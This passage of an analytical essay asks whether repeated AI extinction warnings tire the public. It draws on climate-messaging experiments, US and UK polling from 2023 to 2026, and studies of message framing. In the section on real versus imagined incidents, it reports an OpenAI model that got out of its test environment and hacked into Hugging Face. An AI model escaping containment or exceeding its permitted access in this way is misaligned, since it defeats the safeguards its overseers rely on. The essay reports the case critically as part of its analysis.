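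The questions asked how people felt at that moment in general, not how they felt about the climate, so a participant's dread may have had nothing to do with the climate. This weakens the obvious reading, that a little fear moves people to act and too much paralyses them. Gradidge favours something like this and treats dread as a more intense fear. That reading would fit the fatigue theory if repeated warnings turned fear into dread over the years.

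People also rated their emotions at the end of the survey, after the policy questions, so thinking about policy may have affected their mood. The analysis tested ten emotions against three outcomes, and with 30 tests, one or two results below .05 would be expected by chance. These 418 people also took part in the 63-country tournament, so their answers can't independently confirm what it found about gloom. Each had already received one of the tournament's messages or the literary passage, and the analysis didn't account for which.

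### Most messages do very little

Climate messages of all kinds typically have a small effect. Rode and colleagues combined 76 American experiments, with 76,033 participants in total, and found an average effect of g = 0.08, where g is almost the same measure as d. Messages changed belief in climate change more than they changed support for policy. Attempts to make people sceptical, for example with misinformation, had a larger effect than attempts to persuade them. The researchers couldn't compare fear with hope because too few experiments were about emotion.

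In their main test, Voelkel and colleagues tried the ten most-cited climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by one to four percentage points, and the effects were similar in both parties. None of the ten increased donations. Stanford Woods Institute's *How to talk about climate change across political divides* quotes Willer advising campaigners to be "realistic about the modest effects" of one short message.

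A newer analysis from the University of Geneva has more encouraging results. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of communication strategies to promote climate action* (2026), Mario Herberz and Tobias Brosch compared 15 strategies across 71 studies with 216,000 participants. Almost all the strategies had some positive effect, according to Swissinfo's *Emotions beat facts at promoting climate action, says study*. Emotional stories, images and wonder at nature worked better than scientific evidence. The exception was telling people that success depended on them, which had little or no effect and may even have provoked resistance.

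"Emotional" messages here include ones that make people marvel at a coral reef, so the result doesn't support frightening messages in particular. Other evidence casts doubt on the advantage of emotional messages. Rode and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of message. In *The role of emotion in climate change communication*, 3,463 people listened to a control message or to one of six recordings about extreme weather, which ranged from neutral to emotional. The neutral recordings raised belief, worry and support for action as much as the emotional ones.

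### Most experiments showed a message once

Nearly all these experiments tested the effects of gloomy or hopeful messages, but not whether people tire of hearing them repeatedly. Feinberg and Willer's students read one article, and participants in the tournaments received one message each. Only three of the 24 experiments on hope checked people's engagement later, and all the correlational studies questioned people just once.

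The studies in the Geneva analysis mainly measured a single exposure, Brosch told Sustainability Online in *Emotion can be more effective than scientific information in promoting climate action*. He added that repetition can make messages more effective. He may be right, but the studies he combined can't show it. An experiment by So and Song did repeat climate messages, and the results were opposite for favourable and unfavourable audiences.

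Even a single message gives some evidence about fatigue, because most people in the 63-country tournament had probably been hearing about climate change for years. Their belief in it averaged 85.7 out of 100, and the gloomy message still made them more willing to share, so they had not gone completely numb. They might have reacted even more strongly to their first warning, though, and the tournament had no comparison group of people who had never heard one.

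### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Climate warnings are a useful precedent for AI warnings only where people accept or reject both for similar reasons. Several of the reasons differ, and not all of the differences suggest that AI warnings are more likely to fail.

People can check some of what climate scientists forecast. The planet has measurably warmed, and someone who doubted the forecasts in 2009 has since lived through years of hot summers that might have changed their mind. A warning of extinction can't be partly confirmed in the same way. Smaller disasters caused by AI may make it more believable, but nobody would survive extinction to see the warning confirmed. If a forecaster names a year and nothing happens, people may stop believing other warnings too, which is different from fatigue.

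The warnings also come from different kinds of people. Oil companies spent years casting doubt on climate science, whereas the heads of leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Some people take such a warning as marketing, but others may take it as an unusually honest admission. The climate experiments didn't test how people respond when a warning comes from the industry it is about.

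Nordhaus and Shellenberger thought climate change lacked a villain. AI also has possible villains, including the handful of companies that build the most advanced systems and, in some extinction scenarios, the AI itself. Many of the warnings concern the next few years rather than the end of the century. If people gave climate change a low priority because it was distant and lacked an enemy, warnings about AI should get their attention more easily.

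Dan, from the earlier example, drives a diesel bus for a living, so a climate warning can sound to him like criticism of his job. He has an obvious motive to reject it. Stopping a few companies from building more powerful AI would require much less sacrifice from him, at least for now. He might miss out on future medicines or cheaper services, and if he comes to depend on AI at work, he could start to feel the same pressure to defend it.

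Party loyalty took years to shape opinion on climate change. If politicians take clearly opposed positions on AI extinction, concern could fall sharply among one party's voters and rise among the other's, even if the number of warnings they hear stays the same. Anyone looking only at the national average might mistake this political split for fatigue.

Climate change and AI extinction also need different poll questions. Pew asked whether the Earth was getting warmer, which has a known answer. Whether AI will kill everyone is a forecast, and a thoughtful person might lower their estimate from 5% to 3% in a year because of new evidence about AI safety. On a chart, that drop would look like the drop in belief about warming, but it could mean that people were listening carefully.

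## Looking for fatigue in public responses to AI extinction warnings

People have had less than four years to get tired of AI extinction warnings, compared with almost forty for climate warnings. Many AI warnings came in the spring of 2023 and fewer in the period that followed. Then, in September 2026, one reached a far bigger audience than any before it. If repetition tires people, attention, concern or action should have fallen as the number of warnings grew.

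### The audience for warnings

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI, and the Center for AI Safety released its statement at the end of the same month. CNN's complaint about thin coverage and the low number of searches for "AI extinction" suggest that this burst of warnings didn't attract much attention.

The most useful figures on attention are view counts from X, which Lichtenberg collected for Fortune. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post about resigning from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, which warned that "the world is in peril", drew about 1 million in 48 hours. Anyone comparing the two that spring could have concluded that people were losing interest in researchers who quit with a dire warning.

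On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked for four months after a job at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems under control, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Axios reported over 110 million views in one article and 142 million in another.

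These counts exaggerate the number of people who paid attention. X adds a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so one person can account for several views, and scrolling past a post counts the same as reading it. Lichtenberg mistakenly turns 100 million views into "over 100 million accounts". Sharma's figure also covers only two days, which makes the comparison between posts uneven. But these problems are unlikely to explain why Coxon drew at least 16 times as many views as Leike.

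### Is a revival compatible with fatigue?

The surge makes it unlikely that the public as a whole had permanently tuned out, but it is compatible with temporary fatigue. Someone who heard too much about extinction in 2023 could have ignored the subject for three years and then become interested again.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, though. The staff letter on pacing AI development, signed by more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, had come out only in July, and Sharma's warning was seven months old. People who had noticed those warnings had had little rest from them, and the others may never have followed the subject closely enough to tire of it.

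A simpler explanation is that much of the audience was new. According to Axios, millions of people "discovered" that week that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. Researchers had already done so openly. Hinton had put the risk at 10–20%, so Hubinger's estimate wasn't unusually high. People who first learned of such estimates in September 2026 can't have been tired of them.

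A view count can't show how many of Coxon's readers had also seen the posts by Leike and Sharma, so people who had followed the subject since 2023 may still have scrolled past.

### Why this warning and not the earlier ones?

Lichtenberg thinks the main change was in the public mood, since Coxon's argument was much like the earlier ones. In 2023 people were still marvelling at ChatGPT, and few had a grievance against the industry. By September 2026 many did, because companies were building data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, near their homes. In one survey he cites, 64% of people said building data centres rapidly wasn't a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. People who already disliked AI companies may have been more willing to listen to someone who had just quit one.

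If he is right, the earlier warnings had small audiences because they came too early, and repetition had little to do with it. But his explanation makes the 100 million views harder to interpret. Someone fighting a data centre at the end of their road might share Coxon's post because it embarrasses the industry, without thinking much about extinction.

The response to Sharma's resignation is hard to explain on this account. Three organisations that track opinion on data centres found that it turned against them in February and March 2026. Sharma resigned in that period, yet his post drew far fewer views than Leike's had two years earlier. Lichtenberg could answer that the anger was only beginning.

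He also offers an explanation that depends more on luck. In what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. A cascade can start from something as trivial as which accounts share a post early on. It can spread true and false claims equally well, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence about whether he was right.

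In a cascade, repetition makes a warning more powerful, the opposite of the fatigue claim. Both could be true over different periods. People might find a warning more convincing in a week when everyone is discussing it and be tired of it a year later.

### Concern fell and then recovered

Concern is easier to track than attention, because several pollsters have repeated the same question over the years. The most relevant question is YouGov's, which asks Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in early April 2023, a month before Hinton left Google, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov asked again that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a result from late 2024, YouGov (2025) reports two from 2025, and YouGov (2026) reports one from spring 2026.

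Other pollsters ask about AI in general. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes to it improved for two years and then cooled in 2026. Quinnipiac University asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) gives its latest result, and *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) gives the earlier ones. Pew Research Center asks whether people are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that about half of Americans are, based on Pew's interviews in late June 2026. The exact Pew percentages in the table come from a blog post, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026).

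| Pollster and answer | Results, oldest first |
|---|---|
| YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (December 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025), 45% (April 2026) |
| YouGov: AI's effects on society will be negative | 34% (December 2024), 40% (March 2025), 47% (June 2025), 46% (April 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
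| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited about AI | 37% (2021), 52% (June 2026) |

Each row shows a trend, but the percentages in different rows answer different questions and can't be compared.

The first row comes closest to measuring concern about extinction directly. The fall from 43% to 36% is probably real, since even the smaller sample had about 1,100 people and a margin of error of roughly four points. The one-point difference between April 2023 and April 2026 is too small to be meaningful. After three years of warnings, including the most famous ones, Americans were about as worried as they had been at the start.

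That result counts against both the claim that warnings steadily reduce concern and the hope that they steadily increase it. Nearly half of Americans were already concerned before the Center for AI Safety released its statement, so the campaigners' best-known effort can't explain that concern.

The dip in the middle could still be temporary fatigue, if people tired of the subject in 2023, took a break and recovered by 2025. But concern was lowest after the stretch that critics describe as quiet, when people were presumably hearing fewer warnings. We would expect this timing if people had partly forgotten about the danger. Fatigue could explain it only if the fatigue lasted well after the warnings became less frequent.

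The dip may also have had little to do with extinction, since attitudes to AI in general improved and then worsened in Gallup's surveys too. In YouGov's surveys, pessimism about AI's effects on society rose from 34% to 47% in the same seven months that concern about extinction rose from 36% to 43%. Some people may answer a question about human extinction according to how they feel about AI that month. However, the pollsters disagree on when attitudes began to worsen. Gallup found no decline until 2026, whereas pessimism in YouGov's surveys was already rising in early 2025.

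The people most likely to have come across warnings were also more worried than others. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. In April 2023, YouGov found at least some concern among 63% of people who often used AI tools and 37% of those who never did. If warnings were numbing the people who heard them most, one might expect those people to be less worried than everyone else. But people who worry about AI may read more about it for that reason, and even those who were worried when surveyed may have been more worried a year earlier.

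### The polls of September 2026

Coxon's post gave pollsters a reason to ask about extinction, and journalists soon had several striking percentages to report. In one of the first polls, the research company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for POLITICO between 13 and 15 September. It found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity.

Headlines simplified this. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) stayed close to the poll's wording, but Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported perceived risk as fear. The 63% consisted of 17% who thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Someone in the last group might recognize the risk without fearing it much, as with the risk of a house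 fire.

SmarterArticles wrote that in September "the belief rose on cue". It had earlier cited an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. A rise from 53% to 63% would be impressive if the questions had been the same, but people can see a moderate risk of something they consider unlikely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (The Argument, 2026) adds a poll from the months between, and the table puts all the results in order.

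| Date | Pollster or client | What people were agreeing to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Yahoo News and YouGov | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | POLITICO and Public First | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| 30 September 2026 (published) | Quinnipiac University Poll | I am concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

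Differences between the questions explain much of the change in these results. Differences in who was polled may also contribute, because The Argument polled registered voters and the others polled adults. If the results were read as a trend, belief in AI extinction would have halved over the winter and then nearly tripled by the end of September, and a critic who stopped at the second row could conclude that the public was exhausted.

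A British result also suggests how much the wording matters. In December 2025, nine months before Coxon resigned, YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. After the surge, Quinnipiac found almost the same share, 73%, on a similar question. People readily agree that something "could" be a threat. In YouGov's April 2023 survey, 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 25% thought the same of an alien invasion.

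Concern probably rose in September. YouGov reported that month that Britons were "increasingly worried" about the impact of AI, and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found the same in the United States. But at the end of September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their own lives, about the same share as in March. The warnings may have changed what people thought about the distant danger without changing what they expected from AI in their daily lives.

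All these polls came out within about three weeks of Coxon's post, so they can show that people reacted, but not whether the reaction lasted into the winter or whether the huge volume of coverage eventually tired people out.

### Liberals and conservatives moved apart

Concern has grown among American liberals but not among conservatives, a difference the national average doesn't show. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%.

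A general theory of fatigue doesn't easily explain this, because neither group became less concerned and liberals became much more concerned. Liberals may have heard more of the warnings, or trusted the people giving them more. They may also have turned against AI for other reasons, such as dislike of the companies that make it, and become more willing to believe the warnings.

Conservatives also began to hear a clear message against the warnings. When a reporter asked President Trump on 11 September whether he was concerned about extinction, he said he wasn't, and that he worried about losing the AI race. Two days later he blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things he said would not happen, and later called the fears a hoax. In a YouGov/Economist poll a week after that, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious.

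Trump's remarks could widen the gap, but they can't explain it, because it had probably already been growing for some time. Journalists should check the results by party before concluding that Americans are tired of the warnings.

### Did "nothing" happen after September?

The SmarterArticles post describes the warnings, the media coverage and the reactions of powerful people in September, then says, "Nothing happened." It argues that more than half of Americans tell pollsters AI may destroy humanity, yet they go to work, ask a chatbot to draft their emails and do nothing about the danger.

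Politicians did respond. Within about two days of Coxon's post, the Democratic senator Chris Murphy said AI companies were racing to build "a death machine", and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI kill switch. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who had been among the loudest supporters of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

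Coxon's post can't have prompted all of the activity. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September, with penalties modelled on those for illegal nuclear weapons work, but they had announced it on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned.

The companies responded too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September arguing for a deliberately slower pace of development, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. These statements have some value, although endorsing an essay is easy and none of this made anyone safer by itself.

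SmarterArticles mentions most of these reactions, so its complaint must be about ordinary people. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. The post calls a protest march on 28 February 2026 the most exact measure of the gap between belief and behaviour, because only about 300 people walked through London's King's Cross past the offices of AI companies. The march gives some indication of how few people protested before the surge, but it can't show how anyone reacted to a warning from the following September.

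The post's other main evidence is a March 2026 Gallup survey of what Americans worry about, in which healthcare came first and AI didn't appear. AI wasn't among the 16 subjects Gallup asked about, so respondents couldn't rank it. The survey also came six months too early.

A fair test would compare calls to legislators, new members of campaign groups, donations and protest turnout in the weeks before and after 8 September. It would also allow more time. SmarterArticles published its conclusion on 12 October, about five weeks after Coxon's post, yet it compared AI with causes such as same-sex marriage and restrictions on smoking in public places, which took campaigners decades. The march and the Gallup list don't establish that the public did nothing in September, though that claim may turn out to be roughly true.

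The London march is also poor evidence of fatigue. PauseAI, which organised it with the group Pull the Plug, called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI in Britain, said that every protest had been bigger than the one before. Organisers have an incentive to claim growth, and new marchers could be replacing tired ones. Still, the crowds would probably shrink if campaigners were wearing out.

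### Worried people with other priorities

The gap between concern and action exists, even if SmarterArticles exaggerates it. The best evidence that people don't act because AI is a low priority for them comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine, between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

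These numbers allow a further calculation. If 27% think extinction is likely and 25% think so without making AI a top issue, only about 2% do both:

27% − 25% = 2%

About 7% of the voters who expect extinction (2 out of 27) put AI in their top two issues, compared with about 5% of other voters (4 out of 73). Rounding makes these figures rough, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to make voters hardly any more likely to treat it as a leading issue. Around two-thirds of the voters who put AI in their top two didn't expect extinction, so they presumably cared about something else, such as jobs.

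The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. A woman whose rent has just gone up and whose mother is waiting for an operation may rank the cost of living and healthcare ahead of AI and still be frightened of it. In June 2026, Britons most often named the cost of living, the health service and the economy as important issues (Office for National Statistics, 2026), but it would be odd to conclude that they were indifferent to everything else.

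Low priority is a sign of fatigue only if the priority used to be higher. The Argument's poll measured priority only once, so it can't show a decline. Coleman and colleagues found that extinction ranked near the bottom of Americans' list in July 2022, before the well-known AI warnings began, which suggests it started low.

Voters' priorities can also change suddenly. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but it wasn't clear how much it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections until the Supreme Court did it. He thinks voters treat the dangers of AI as theoretical for now. If so, a visible disaster might move them much more than another warning, even a newly worded one. The September surge came after the poll, so it may already have changed some voters' priorities.

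### Worried people with little to do

People have taken plenty of action against AI where they could see what to do. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to a count that Lichtenberg cites. The governors of Texas, a Republican, and Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both welcomed the industry but later moved to pause or restrict new building.

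It is easy to see why. Suppose a company applies to build a data centre beside the depot where Dan, the bus driver, works. He can go to a planning meeting and speak to a councillor who needs his vote. If enough neighbours come, the council may refuse permission, and he'll know that he won. If he wants to prevent extinction instead, he has no such meeting to go to. He won't see his efforts make a difference, and he won't find out for years whether the campaign worked.

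The comparison is imperfect. Noise and electricity bills affect Dan directly and soon, so people may fight data centres because they care more about these problems, not just because it is easier. But the campaigns show that Americans weren't too tired of the subject of AI to organise against it.

People also act on their own when they can. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of people deliberately limited how much they used AI, mostly because of privacy and security. Doing so could protect their own data, but giving up a chatbot does much less about extinction, because companies will go on building more powerful systems without that customer. People can therefore fear extinction and still use chatbots, much as people who fear climate change can still fly, which weakens SmarterArticles' suggestion that chatbot users can't really believe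 in the danger.

Large numbers of Americans support government action, the obvious remedy for extinction risk. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down. Asked to choose a pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it. Agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, but people who had stopped caring would have little reason to do it.

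The public has much less faith that governments will act well. In an NBC News poll, voters trusted neither party to handle the issue (The Washington Times, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

In Witte's terms, these people may lack response efficacy. But the same doubts could make some of them angrier and more active, so the polls can't show how much inaction those doubts explain.

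A campaigner could tell these explanations apart by asking people who are worried about extinction what they have done before and what they do now. Someone who has never written to a legislator about AI may have other priorities or see no point in writing. Fatigue is a plausible explanation for someone who wrote three letters in 2023, went to two meetings and now deletes the group's emails unread, although she may have stopped because nobody replied.

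## Which features of a warning keep or lose an audience

Campaigners can't control how many warnings people have already heard, but they can choose what to put in the next one. Researchers have tested a few of these choices in messages about AI. For others, the best evidence comes from another field, such as weather forecasting, and some popular advice is conjecture. The AI experiments mostly measured immediate reactions, so they can't show what people get tired of over time.

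### Do extinction stories crowd out other worries?

Critics often argue that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, each with an opening passage, about either AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

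The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = .051). In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance.

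This is fairly good evidence, specific to AI, that a newspaper can run a story about extinction without making its readers care less about deepfakes. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it doesn't settle whether extinction warnings divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention. A regulator with a fixed budget can't investigate two dangers as easily as a reader can worry about both.

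The result is also weak evidence against fatigue, because people who read five alarming headlines in a row ended up more concerned about catastrophe. But no group read just one headline, so the fifth may have added nothing.

### The Harvard talk

Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 about the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 of the roughly 180 people present answered the same survey before and after the event.

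The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but the change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Heard or read before the event | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
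|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Another warning had less effect on people who had heard more of them. Doom fatigue could explain this, but we would expect the same pattern if nobody was tired. A newcomer heard several arguments for the first time that evening and had a reason to change their estimate, while someone who had already read the book and its critics heard little that was new.

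Other details fit familiarity better than fatigue. If repeated warnings had worn down people's concern, those who had heard the most should have arrived with lower estimates, but the groups' initial estimates were similar. Participants had also chosen to spend an evening hearing more about extinction, though people sick of the subject had probably stayed at home.

The fall among self-described experts is very weak evidence. Only two of the ten lowered their estimates, and a drop of one answer band each would be enough to produce the average of −4. Those two may have found one of Kestin's counterarguments convincing, such as his suggestion that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

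The same pattern has appeared on subjects that few people could be tired of hearing about. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that helps people write a story about how a policy problem, such as a cyberattack on satellites, would affect their own lives. Writing the story generally had more effect on people who knew little about the subject.

The Harvard survey is a poor guide to how much a talk would change the public's views. Before the talk, the audience's median estimate was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in a 2023 survey. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an obvious interest in the result. The study had no comparison group, and some people may have raised their estimates because they thought he wanted them to. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the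 talk, when an hour of unfamiliar arguments could have made people realise how little they had known.

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. This is some evidence against the view that people who know the arguments best stop caring, although worried experts may be more likely to study AI safety in the first place.

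### Should a warning start with extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and their paper lists no separate funder. Participants saw four messages at a time and chose the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about extinction did worst overall, though they ranked fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

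A ranking like this can't show that extinction messages put people off. Someone who found all 18 messages convincing would still have had to choose some as the least likely to make them act. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly written message could lower its average. A single message about an AI therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health.

A British trial also found extinction less motivating than several other harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a tech founder new to AI safety, reports that Social Change Lab measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act after reading about various harms. Environmental harm scored 100 on the trial's index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These are index scores, not percentages of people willing to act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real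 petition for AI regulation.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches social movements, used *How to mobilize people on AI risk* to ask donors for $52,750 to run message experiments of this kind, but that request doesn't show who paid for the trial.

Extinction came last in both tests, so a campaigner who wants signatures from the general public would probably do better to start with something closer to people's lives. It is less clear what that should be, because jobs came first in the American test but well behind environmental harm in the British one. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues also found that people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own jobs with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

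### Real incidents and imagined ones

Campaigners can describe something an AI system has already done or a disaster that might happen. Engagious, an American research company, compared the two approaches more or less by accident. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions as they listened to a script.

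The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with a real incident in which an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed catastrophic risk as scaremongering.

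This was tested only weakly on AI. The August groups contained different people, and Engagious had also changed other parts of the script. For example, it now admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. Engagious doesn't report in its summary how many people took part or who paid for the research.

Evidence from other subjects suggests that vivid stories make a danger feel real more reliably than they change what people want done about it. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that their personalised stories made both problems feel closer than expert-written stories did, by 0.36 standard deviations for cuts to science funding and 0.38 for the satellite attack. The personalised stories shifted policy attitudes by 0.54 for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents who read letters written as if from 2050 felt more empathy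 for people living then, but their support for climate policies and their donations didn't detectably change.

A real incident also has awkward details that a campaigner may want to leave out. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) relays computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's point that, in the Hugging Face case, the safeguards that normally prevent hacking were off for the test and engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Readers who learn about the missing safeguards later may feel that the campaigner tricked them. Ball was also unimpressed when Jacob Coxon cited this incident after CNN asked him how AI could cause extinction. The incident is good evidence that a leading company can fail to contain an AI system, but many more steps would have to follow before everyone died.

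### Certainty or a probability?

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves no room for doubt. Critics notice such certainty, and sometimes see it where a writer meant to leave some doubt. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, says that the book and the scenario *AI 2027* both claim superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. But *AI 2027* has two endings, and humanity survives in one.

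A stated probability is more modest, but it can sound invented. Ball complains that nobody asked how Evan Hubinger had arrived at his estimate of more than 10%, which seemed to Ball "plucked out of thin air". Field notes that experts' estimates range from effectively zero, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A journalist who reports only one of these numbers gives readers a false impression of agreement. Readers would learn more if the journalist said whose estimate it was, what reasons that person gave and how far other experts disagreed.

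None of these AI experiments compared a warning that sounded certain with one that gave a probability. The best evidence on this choice comes from other research, on warnings that turned out to be wrong.

### False alarms and revised dates

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect of false alarms in the laboratory for his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He told volunteers that they were about to receive a painful electric shock and then cancelled it. When he threatened them again, their bodies showed less fear.

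Simmons and Sutter (2009) looked for the same effect in American tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by between 12% and 29%. The likely reason is that people who had sheltered for nothing were slower to shelter again, although the casualty records don't show people's reasoning.

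LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Participants trusted the advice less and followed it less often when it had produced more false alarms, though the effect was modest. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made little difference. Telling people the probability of freezing led to better decisions and made them more likely to follow the advice.

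False alarms reduce trust, which is a different problem from fatigue. A forecaster who had predicted a specific year and been wrong wouldn't regain trust by issuing fewer warnings.

Forecasts about AI have already shifted both later and earlier. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Late that year its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected the key developments around 2030. Critics could have taken this as proof that he had cried wolf. But the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, moved its forecasts earlier again. It gives a unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

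The forecasters revised their dates before reaching them, and 2027 hasn't started yet, so neither change was a false alarm. The dates were also for the arrival of powerful AI, not human extinction. But readers who remember only "2027" and "everyone dies" will put the two together, and if people are still alive in 2028, they will probably blame the project for a prediction it didn't make.

Warnings that give a date for extinction carry a bigger risk of losing the audience's trust. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If that doesn't happen, he will still have described their belief fairly, but few people will remember that he wrote "could". A tornado forecaster can regain trust by getting the next warning right, but Coxon couldn't, because nobody would be left if an extinction warning came true.

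Borrowing from the weather research, a writer who gives a date should also give a probability and say exactly what is supposed to happen by then. When a forecast changes, publishing the old and new dates together, with the reason for the change, is safer than quietly dropping the old one. This may protect trust in AI forecasts, but that is conjecture.

### Who is speaking, and what do they gain?

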